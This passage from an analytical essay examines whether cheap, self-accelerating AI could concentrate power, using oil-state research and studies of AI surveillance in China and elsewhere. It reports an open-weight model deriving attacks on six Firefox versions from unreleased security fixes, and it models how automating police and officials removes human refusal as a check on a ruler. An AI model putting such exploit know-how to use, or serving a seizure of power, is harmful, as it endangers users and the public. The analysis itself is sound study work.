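AI is also getting cheaper quickly. The cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year, 54 times faster than the cost of electricity fell in the century before 1973, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

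Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by about 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to about 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, the trend depends on economics and competition policy as well as engineering, and a merger of the leading companies could slow it. Nils Lehr, a reader, commented on the article that investors are covering the companies' losses, so some of the fall may be a subsidy rather than a real saving. The subsidy could end, though it is hard to see how it could explain a fall of more than 700-fold.

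If costs fall 13-fold a year, work that costs $1 million today will cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. Poorer users can then do what only rich ones could afford before, as happened with printing. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested one such case using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked out from the fixes how to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

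Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily favour the companies behind the leaders. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the leading companies' models are also getting cheaper at any given level of ability, so open models threaten them less than it seems. Still, the open models in the AI Security Institute's tests were much cheaper than the closed ones they matched. On tasks that both could solve every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive work, and argues that the long-term future of these models depends more on economics than on ability. Closed models would then keep the work for which being slightly better is worth a lot of money, which may well include planning military campaigns and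 designing the next model.

### When AI helps to build AI

The factors described so far allow developers who are behind to catch up if they have enough chips and time. Using AI to do AI research could change this, because the company with the best model would also have the best system for doing that research.

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes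 about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate, and what Anthropic has learned about research with AI stays inside the company for now. Such secrecy is a company's choice, and it widens the leader's advantage whether or not AI does most of the research.

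Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and the number of chips stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling the speed without more chips would take about 3.5 times as much labour. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that counting these extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but training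 compute does not include the compute used for experiments.

Which side is right affects who can catch up with the leading AI developer. If experiments are the bottleneck, the leader's advantage comes largely from the chips that run them, which rivals can buy and governments can count or restrict. If AI labour matters more, the advantage comes from a model that its owner may refuse to sell.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

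How much stronger the leader is depends on how fast capability grows as well as on the follower's lag in months. If capability doubles every *d* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. Capability has no natural unit, so it may help to think of it as the amount of useful research a model can do in a day.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 1.4 |
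|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2 weeks |

The same delay can therefore become a larger gap in power as progress speeds up, and followers have to catch up faster and faster just to hold their position. How much the gap matters depends on the task. A company that writes letters eight times as well as its rivals may gain little, because ordinary letters were already good enough. But an attacker who finds flaws in computer networks eight times as fast as defenders can fix them may be able to shut down a government's systems. A lag can also protect people. The AI Security Institute describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before anyone can download similar abilities without safeguards.

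### Will the followers keep up?

The case for diffusion rests on how well followers have done with fewer resources. In Greenblatt's formula, a country with seven times as much research compute and the same labour would make progress about 2.4 times as fast. The United States has roughly seven times China's total compute, although much of it serves customers rather than research. Yet the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have stayed about three or four months behind the leading models on general tests for over a year. Chinese developers should have fallen steadily further behind if each country had to rely on its own work. But followers know which approaches work, and they can read published research, hire people from the leading companies, and train their models on the outputs of leading ones.

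A leader might pull away because these advantages may disappear. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says the first developer to automate AI research could start a feedback loop, in which better AI does better research and soon produces even better AI. A rival that reached the same point a few months later might already be far behind. But 80,000 Hours also says the loop could end quickly and let laggards catch up, or developers could come to rely less on expensive training and more on computation when the AI is used, which smaller companies could afford.

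If diffusion keeps pace as progress accelerates, the lag should shrink along with the doubling time, from three months to six weeks and then to two weeks. If a leader is pulling away, the lag will stay the same or grow. So far, the lag has hardly changed over a year in which Anthropic's progress may have doubled in speed. This slightly favours the view that a leader is pulling away, but the evidence is weak because the tests differ and METR's estimate might be nearer 1.3.

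The comparison also has to include closed rivals and unreleased models. A company that is six months ahead of every open-weight model has not pulled away from everyone if another company is only two weeks behind it. An evaluator would need to know when each company's best internal model first reached a given level. METR could examine Anthropic's internal results only because Anthropic gave it access, but a law could require every leading company to report those dates.

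## Do rulers need the public if AI does the work?

A legislature would pass a law like that only if its members had some reason to care what the public wants. Some writers think the main reason is that governments have always needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight, which lets people ask for something in return. If AI did the work instead, governments could refuse those demands. This is a serious determinist argument because it describes a mechanism that could operate in any country, whatever its constitution.

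Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and rule by decree. The operation has 10,000 posts for police, clerks, drivers and technicians, and it fails if 15% of them go unfilled. With a person in every post, 1,500 refusals stop it. If machines fill 90% of the posts, the operation succeeds even if all 1,000 remaining people refuse.

More generally, if machines fill a share *a* of the posts and the operation fails when a share *q* of all posts goes unfilled, stopping it requires a share *q* / (1 − *a*) of the remaining staff to refuse.

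| Posts that machines fill | People left | Share of them who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 15% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 30% |
| 70% | 3,000 | 50% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 75% |
| 85% | 1,500 | 100% |
| 90% | 1,000 | Too few people to stop it |

The staff lose their veto once machines fill more than 85% of the posts. This calculation assumes that all posts matter equally, which is rarely true. If only twenty engineers can keep the data centre running, they can still stop the president. But the president will know who they are, and can pay them well and have them watched.

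### Why governments pay for schools

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after people because people either bring in revenue or could threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Technology companies have given programmers free meals and done their laundry because rivals wanted to hire them. If AI does the same work for less, the financial reason disappears. Parents may still want a human teacher, but the government no longer gains financially by paying for the school.

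Drago and Laine compare this future with rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from their citizens. Many of these states have served their people badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI's version to be worse, because oil runs out and people have to pump and guard it, while AI keeps improving and could do the guarding too. They suggest that one sign of the curse taking hold would be taxes on AI companies pushing corporate tax's share of government revenue towards the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, corporate tax's share averaged 11.5% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

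One of Drago and Laine's own examples shows that income from natural resources does not alone determine how a ruler treats the public. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each of them for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, think autocrats with oil spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan did fight a long rebellion in the 1970s. But Omanis could not vote their sultan out either, which shows that a government can keep people healthy and comfortable without giving them any say in how it rules.

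### Losing the economy, the culture and the state together

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that no ruler has to plan. It distinguishes two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is easy to overlook because it comes from institutions having always needed people to run.

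In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Businesses therefore mostly make what ordinary people want to buy. If AI did most of the work, fewer people would earn the money to buy things, and businesses would make what whoever still had money wanted. The state could also become less responsive to ordinary people. Police officers can refuse an order, and officials can apply a harsh rule leniently, but machines that replaced them might do neither. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need AI just to find out what their rights were.

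A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with their communities. If AI systems wrote, selected and discussed most of what people read, a harmful ideology could survive without many human believers.

Each loss could make the others worse. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend some of the money lobbying against limits on AI. Remedies can also backfire. If the government taxes AI and sends everyone a monthly payment, people come to rely on the government for their income at a time when it no longer needs them.

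The two accounts differ over who gains. Drago and Laine expect a small number of people to end up with the money and power, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that even owners and ministers could lose control, because they would be approving decisions they no longer understood. Evidence about oil-rich dictators helps in judging the first possibility but is of little use for the second. Kulveit and colleagues also don't estimate how strong any of their mechanisms is, so even if all of them are real, it remains unclear whether voters could overcome them.

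### Why elites gave other people the vote

In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), Moritz von Knebel reviews existing research and draws three main reasons why an elite would hand power to people who have less of it. Economic growth made some societies more equal, so the rich had less to fear from poor voters. Governments at war needed willing soldiers and taxpayers. Factory owners needed educated workers. Automation could weaken all three reasons.

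AI could also remove advantages that have helped democracies outdo dictatorships. Soviet planners, for instance, could never process enough information to run an economy well from the centre, but AI might let future planners do so. A democracy could then fall behind its rivals even if its elite was happy with elections, in the way Dafoe's theory of competition describes.

The political scientist Carles Boix (2021) argues in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that the kind of work matters more than the need for workers. The first factories in Manchester needed many unskilled workers but paid them badly. Inequality rose, and at most well-off men could vote. In the early twentieth century, assembly lines and electric motors increased demand for semi-skilled and skilled workers, which raised their wages. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality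 to 1 when one person has everything, fell from about 0.5 or more in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3 in North America and western Europe by the mid-twentieth. The rich could then lose an election without losing very much, and democracy became secure.

Boix thinks the most likely outcome of AI is "quasi-automation", in which employers still need highly skilled people but hardly anyone else. Inequality would resemble that of early Manchester, though average incomes would be far higher. Under full automation, only the owners of capital would gain.

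Boix and von Knebel both use the theory that rich people accept democracy more readily if they can move their wealth away from a government that taxes it too heavily. Oil fields can't move, which is one explanation for why oil states stay authoritarian. Boix expects AI know-how to be easy to move, which should help democracy. Von Knebel worries that data and compute may make wealth hard to move, as oil does. Both are partly right, since a company can send a model's weights abroad in minutes but can't send a data centre. If Boix is right, voters may keep their elections but find it hard to tax the companies that earn most of the money.

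### Does being needed bring the vote?

Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, according to studies that von Knebel cites. Democracy is also much more common in rich countries. Boix reports that in the decades after the Second World War, 75% of the countries in the richest fifth were democracies, compared with 9% of those in the poorest two-fifths. These patterns fit the idea that rulers share power with people they need. But wars also discredit and topple governments, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. Von Knebel also leaves out revolutions and looks only at changes that leaders began or helped along, which is bound to make leaders' calculations look important.

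Some rulers have depended on people without giving them any political power. Planters in the American South lived off the work of enslaved people, who had no vote and no legal way to withhold their labour. The Soviet Union needed millions of soldiers and engineers and never let them choose between parties. People who are needed gain power only if they can refuse as a group and survive doing it, which depends heavily on the law, unions and how much force the government is willing to use.

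Fear of revolution may have mattered more than von Knebel allows. Von Knebel's review concludes that it was probably not the main force behind modern democracy, partly because countries where many citizens own guns are not especially democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger to a government, because crowds and general strikes can bring one down without many guns. Von Knebel also mentions that Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, reportedly said that the aim was to prevent the need for revolution. If fear of revolution was a major cause of democracy, replacing police and soldiers with AI would weaken citizens more than replacing accountants would.

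People can also keep their power after others have stopped needing their work. Retired people seldom work and don't serve in armies, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. A defender of the dependence argument could answer that the government still needs their children and grandchildren, who expect to grow old too. No country has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody's work was needed.

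### What did oil do to governments?

Oil states come closest to a test, since their governments can pay their bills without taxing most of their citizens. Researchers have argued about them for decades. In a review titled *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and some of their estimates suggested that resources helped democracy. They used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that a lasting peculiarity such as an old monarchy could not create a false link.

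In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced much oil per head before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without substantial oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. The political scientist Ranjit Lall later corrected the original analysis for missing data, and the result supported Andersen and Ross.

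If they are right, oil did little to protect dictators until their governments received the money. This complicates the comparison with AI, whose profits now go mainly to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that nationalised its AI companies, or took most of their profits in tax, would look more like the oil states of the 1980s, even if it intended to share the money with everyone.

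A country's existing institutions also matter. In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) studied what happened when the world price of a country's main export rose. These windfalls had no effect in democracies and almost none in deeply entrenched autocracies, but they made moderately entrenched autocracies harsher. Kazakhstan, for example, dropped from −4 to −6 in 2002 on their scale from −10 (extreme autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), after the price of oil had doubled in three years.

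El Salvador fell further, from −1 to −6 in 1977, after a fraudulent election and a violent crackdown. Its main export was coffee, whose price had been rising by 41% a year. Coffee needs huge numbers of pickers, so the government still depended on its people's labour. Caselli and Tesei's explanation for such cases is that a windfall makes holding power more valuable and gives rulers more money to defend it. If that is the main mechanism, the harm done by oil and coffee is weaker evidence for the dependence argument than it first seems, though large AI revenues would tempt a ruler in the same way.

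In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of twelve countries that had an oil boom with a weighted mix of countries that had a similar earlier history but no such boom. After oil discoveries had peaked, the twelve were on average 8% less democratic than their comparison mixes. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Norway fits the same pattern. It was a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and it now has an oil fund worth over $300,000 per inhabitant.

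Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the resource curse, if it exists at all, is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while producing a lot of oil. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) pooled the results of earlier studies and found an overall negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably between regions and institutions.

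Together, these studies are strong evidence against the claim that non-tax revenue must produce autocracy. They are more reassuring for citizens of established democracies than for anyone else, though oil may have some effect even in those countries. Smith and Waldner describe research on American states which found that income from oil and coal was associated with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor.

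However, oil has only replaced taxpayers. Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and its police, judges and soldiers are human. Even dictators with oil have needed people to obey them. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues in 1978, when oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the exports. The following February the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell. The oil workers and soldiers could not have done this if machines had pumped the oil and guarded the palace. The history of oil therefore doesn't show how a government would behave if it needed neither taxpayers nor soldiers.

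### What could citizens keep?

The best hope for people in democracies is that they already have votes, property and courts. Boix uses the term "re-equilibration" for the way elections deal with shocks. If AI puts many voters out of work, for example, politicians who want to keep their jobs have to offer retraining, income or limits on the technology. Democracies turned into dictatorships 69 times between 1800 and 2007. Half of these cases were in countries with incomes below $2,500 a head, in 1996 dollars, and none were in countries above $10,000. But this record ends before the research institute V-Dem stopped classing Hungary, a much richer country, as a democracy. All these countries also still needed their workers, so their history may not be a good guide to what happens if AI does the work.

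Boix worries that money will stop elections from doing this job. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10 to 15% of the money in federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. Relying on courts is also a problem, because a judge who orders a president to leave office needs police to carry out the order. If machines do the policing, the ruling works only if they obey the court, and someone must have decided that before the dispute began.

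Governments could also give people a share of the income from AI. Boix suggests "universal basic capital", under which everyone would receive capital at birth and could spend the returns as an adult. A tax on robots could pay for it. Owning capital is probably safer than receiving a benefit, because a government can cut a benefit in its next budget. In 2016 Alaska's governor roughly halved the yearly dividend that residents receive from the state's oil fund, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take, as long as courts protected them.

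Universal basic capital is the reply that depends most on acting before automation. Boix would introduce it only if AI had already reduced the number of jobs and created a permanently unemployed class. If the dependence argument is right, that would be too late, because people who had lost their jobs could no longer stop production, and so would have lost much of their power to demand shares.

Automation may also be slow or partial. In the example of the cancelled election, even with half the posts automated, the staff could still stop the president if 30% of them refused. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers displaced by earlier machines. Slow change gives people more time to act, but they may not recognise when they need to. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes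 over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all tasks. Workers in that model would earn the most shortly before they lost most of their leverage, so they might see little reason to strike.

People under autocracies have fewer protections. They have no free elections to correct the government's course, and courts that answer to the ruler won't protect their shares. Many are protected only by the possibility that soldiers and officials will one day refuse orders, and automation would remove that possibility.

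## Has AI strengthened autocratic governments so far?

No autocracy has yet automated its police and officials on that scale. Even in China, neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations still do much of the surveillance, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out. But governments have used narrower kinds of AI for about a decade, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

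A government can become stronger by getting better at stopping its opponents or at running the country, but one doesn't guarantee the other. A ruler whose police arrest every critic may stay in power for years and still ruin the harvest because nobody dares to report that the seed is bad.

### Can AI make central control efficient?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A dictatorship concentrates information and decisions in one place. In the twentieth century nobody could process that much information fast enough to decide well, which Harari considers one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. Machine learning usually works better with more data, so a government that puts complete records on a billion people into one database should get better algorithms than one that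 protects privacy and has partial records on a million. Centralization, which used to handicap dictatorships, could then become their main advantage. Harari doesn't call this inevitable, and says other inventions may spread information out again.

The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave a different explanation for the weakness of central control. Much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date, such as a shipper's knowledge that a particular boat will sail half empty next week. Most of it never reaches a planner. Prices allow other people to act on it anyway. For example, a firm will use less tin when tin becomes expensive, even if it doesn't know why tin is scarce.

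On Hayek's account, a faster computer helps a planner only with the information that reaches the computer. Phones and sensors have eased this limit since 1945. A payment app can now record most of a city's sales as they happen, but it can't record what people would have bought, or whom they would have voted for, if the government had let them choose.

### What frightened people leave out

Autocrats get worse information when people are afraid to speak. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, point out that a democratic government can learn from elections, opposition parties and newspapers when a policy is failing. An autocrat who suppresses them has to rely on officials, who often have reasons to hide bad news. China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. But local authorities punished a doctor in Wuhan who warned of a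 similar illness in late 2019, and they kept reporting no new cases until important political meetings were over.

Machine learning can also reinforce a government's mistakes. Suppose the police train a system to find dissidents on their own arrest records. If they have mostly arrested members of one minority, the system will direct them to that minority again, and the next version will learn from the new arrests. This happens in democracies too, but there the people it harms can protest or go to court with some chance of success. Farrell and colleagues expect autocrats to notice such errors much later, if at all.

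*Spirals of Delusion* offered little direct evidence for this. In Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell described its arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that people who fear punishment stop writing what they think, which leaves less useful information in the text that AI learns from. Yang tested this with data on Chinese censorship. The abstract of an earlier version, which Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes, reports that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression.

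This is good evidence that the problem exists, but a less accurate censor may still be useful. The government could also train its censor on text from elsewhere, such as Taiwan, where people write freely in Chinese about subjects that people on the mainland avoid. A model trained on that text might detect criticism that was missing from mainland data.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

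The best field evidence is about suppression. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a database built from news reports to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They matched these with records of facial-recognition purchases by local police and other security agencies.

When a prefecture had more unrest in one quarter, its security agencies bought more facial recognition in the next. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest led to purchases about 0.2 standard deviations higher, or nearly 0.4 when estimated with a method designed to isolate cause and effect. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer police officers, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks.

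It is harder to find out whether the technology worked, because agencies bought most of it where they already had trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular place. They predicted from these conditions how much unrest each prefecture should have had, and then checked whether earlier purchases of AI weakened the link:

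Unrest = *a* × (AI already bought) + *b* × (weather that favours unrest) + *c* × (AI already bought × weather that favours unrest) + other factors

With every variable measured in standard deviations, *b* was about 0.95 and *c* about −0.27. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, an increase of one standard deviation in favourable weather therefore added about 0.95 standard deviations of unrest. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, it added about 0.68, just over a quarter less. A similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced the effect by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

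AI bought by public bodies other than security agencies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against explaining the result by better government in places that buy a lot of technology. Differences in police hiring didn't explain the result either.

The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a reduction of about 2% to one of about 54%. Agencies chose how much AI to buy, whereas no one controlled the weather, and an agency that bought more AI may also have recruited more informers, which could account for some of the reduction. News reports are an imperfect measure of unrest, since a government that suppresses protests may also suppress reports of them. Beraja and colleagues reply that China has generally not censored news of local unrest, and that their counts closely match those of Radio Free Asia. They do not claim that China's stability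 rests mainly on AI.

The contracts also helped the companies that won them. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for shops and other commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other. This gives little support to strict technological determinism, because the cycle began with a government that wanted surveillance and paid for it. Beraja and colleagues also note that American military spending helped to create the internet, so a government doesn't have to be autocratic to speed up a technology it wants.

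Winning such a contract also made a firm three times as likely to start exporting. In a separate working paper on the trade in facial recognition, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import it from China, above all in years of unrest. However, *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a collection of studies, mentions one that uses new data to question whether autocracies prefer Chinese AI. A sale is also weak evidence of repression, because the software is of little use without cameras, records and trained police.

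### Censors and false alarms

AI has changed censorship as well as street policing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), censors who once deleted posts after people had read them can now automatically block many before they spread. Citizens respond by censoring themselves or using coded language, which gives the censors less to learn from.

Any such system also needs a threshold, a level of suspicion above which the government acts. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that every setting leaves the government exposed. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning a protest, and the police can choose between two settings:

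| Threshold | Planners found | Planners missed | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | About 100,000 |
| High | 400 | 600 | About 1,000 |

If the police use the low threshold, more than 99% of the people they question have done nothing, and being questioned may turn some of them into opponents. The police miss most of the planners if they use the high threshold. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how some governments, including China's, tighten control until it causes a backlash and then abruptly loosen it.

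PRIO gives the example of the 2022 protests against China's pandemic lockdowns, which grew over months despite extensive censorship and surveillance. The protests show that surveillance can fail, but not how many other protests it prevented. Human informers make false accusations too, so what matters is whether AI reduces the errors. A better system might find 900 planners and wrongly flag only 1,000 other people. False alarms also restrain some governments much less, because they are willing to detain innocent people in very large numbers.

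### Six systems in six countries

Democracies buy surveillance systems too. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared six AI systems, four from democracies and two from autocracies. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea through procurement, testing and oversight to its current state, and looked for features that help with authoritarian practices, such as punishing people before they have done anything. They expected these features to differ a good deal between democracies and autocracies.

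| System | Use | A weakness they found | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | Number-plate cameras in over 6,000 American cities | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | 13 British police forces | Officers have wide freedom to decide what use is proportionate | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Cancelled |
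| Lavender | Identifying targets for the Israeli military in Gaza | Analysts reportedly checked each target for 20 seconds | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Policing in Xinjiang, China | It treats arbitrary signs, such as facial expressions, as suspicious | Expanding |
| Sfera | Paying by face on the Moscow metro | Russia's law on biometric data exempts the security agencies | Expanding |

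In both democracies and autocracies, officials connected databases that people had never expected the police to see, and safeguards were mostly not applied in practice. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that the targets identified by its Lavender system are lawful under international law. Investigative journalists reported that the analysts confirmed only that the target was male, even though the system misidentified about one person in ten.

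Moscow introduced Sfera, the facial recognition system in its metro, as a convenience for passengers. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting, and they arrested some former protesters before public holidays, when no protest had begun. In Xinjiang the police collect extensive data, including medical, location and electricity records, and use advanced image recognition to identify members of the Uyghur minority. But simple rules, rather than machine learning, decide whom to detain, so mass repression there did not require very capable AI.

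Surveillance systems without a central owner have also escaped accountability, so dividing ownership does not by itself protect the people recorded. Flock Safety, a private company, sells cameras to businesses and homeowners' associations, which own the local data. Federal agencies have used informal arrangements with these customers and local police to get around state laws on sharing the data. When someone misuses it, the company, the police and the customers can blame each other.

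The six cases can't show how common any of this is, because Sania and colleagues chose them partly for their variety and for the amount of information available in English. They also looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left preventive features for later research. That omission may hide the most important difference between the countries. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, found that it was biased and performed worse than the existing method, and cancelled it. An applicant it wrongly flagged might have faced questions about a benefit claim, whereas a Uyghur whom the police wrongly flag in Xinjiang may end up in a camp. Similar software had very different consequences, as we would expect under the intermediate view, D = f(T, I).

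### What AI does for citizens

*Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (Jungherr, 2023) considers separately how AI affects self-rule, equality, elections, and the rivalry between democracies and autocracies, questions that people often treat as one.

The best case for AI as a help to democracy is that it can help people govern themselves. A language model can sort and summarise 10,000 contributions to a public debate, which is more than anyone could read. In an experiment that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, several thousand people in Britain discussed political questions in small groups. A model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, and participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Group members' views also moved closer together.

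This experiment gives clearer evidence of cause and effect than a study of Chinese police purchases can, but the effect on power is much smaller. The participants were volunteers, and no government had to act on what they agreed. Jungherr also warns that AI tends to favour typical opinions. A summary of 10,000 contributions might please most people but leave out the objections of a village that a new road would destroy.

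Jungherr is more pessimistic about equality. AI learns from past records, and poor people and minorities often appear too rarely in surveys and too often in police files. A government that relied on such data could underestimate what these groups want and overestimate how dangerous they are.

Jungherr expects AI to have little direct effect on election results. People vote rarely and in secret, which makes individual votes hard to predict, and rival parties can buy similar tools. But if voters believe that AI can secretly control elections, a losing candidate has an excuse to reject the result, even if no manipulation took place.

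Autocracies may be able to give developers more personal data than democracies can, as Harari expected, but so far this has not put them ahead in general-purpose AI. The leading models are American, and the best Chinese open-weight models have stayed a few months behind. Developers train these models largely on text, much of it public, so medical records and camera footage help less than Harari's example suggests. Such data may still help a great deal with recognising faces or tracking people.

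### From cameras to more capable AI

All the measured effects come from systems far weaker than those now on sale. Police can use facial recognition to identify a person in a square. With a capable language model, they can also read everything that person has written, work out whom they trust, and draft a message to frighten or persuade each of them. The estimate for facial recognition can't be scaled up to predict the effect of language models, because language models would replace different kinds of work.

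It would also change the information problem. Harari's claim about processing is stronger than it was in 2018, since a ministry can now have a model read all its correspondence. A model could check a governor's report of a good harvest against satellite pictures and grain sales, making it riskier for officials to lie. Such a check would have helped less in Wuhan, where the authorities punished the doctor for raising the alarm. Citizens who suspect that every conversation reaches the police may reveal even less than they do now.

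Capable AI might also free rulers from having to choose between loyal and competent subordinates, a choice that has weakened many of them. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model of dictatorship that does not involve AI. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but makes the consequences of losing power later worse. The dictator then cares more about subordinates' loyalty than their competence, and makes worse decisions. An AI adviser could be both obedient and competent, but it would be of little use to a ruler who had it retrained whenever it gave unwelcome advice.

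Autocrats might keep power even if AI left them as badly informed as before. The arguments of Hayek and of Farrell and colleagues are mainly about how well a government rules, but a government can rule badly for decades if its opponents cannot organise. The evidence from China suggests that AI already makes organising harder. The evidence so far is a better guide to which governments will use stronger AI against their citizens than to how well those citizens will be able to resist.

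## Does making dangerous AI safe require central control?

Governments usually justify surveillance as a way to keep people safe, and with advanced AI they may sometimes be right. If a model could guide any biology student through making a new virus, many people who dislike surveillance would want somebody to watch for students who might do it. Some writers conclude that even democracies will have to let only a very small group control the most capable AI.

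Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI capabilities would let a small group cause mass harm.
2. Once such a capability has spread, nobody can take it back.
3. Defences will not catch up in time.
4. Therefore a few people must hold the capability, under strict supervision.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If AI helped small groups only with ordinary crimes, the police could deal with them. If governments could recall a model as they recall a faulty car, they could let everyone use it until something went wrong. If defenders could stop every new attack within a day, wide access would be only a nuisance. Even if all three premises are true, they don't settle how few people should have access or whether those people must all answer to the same authority.

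### Bostrom's easy bombs

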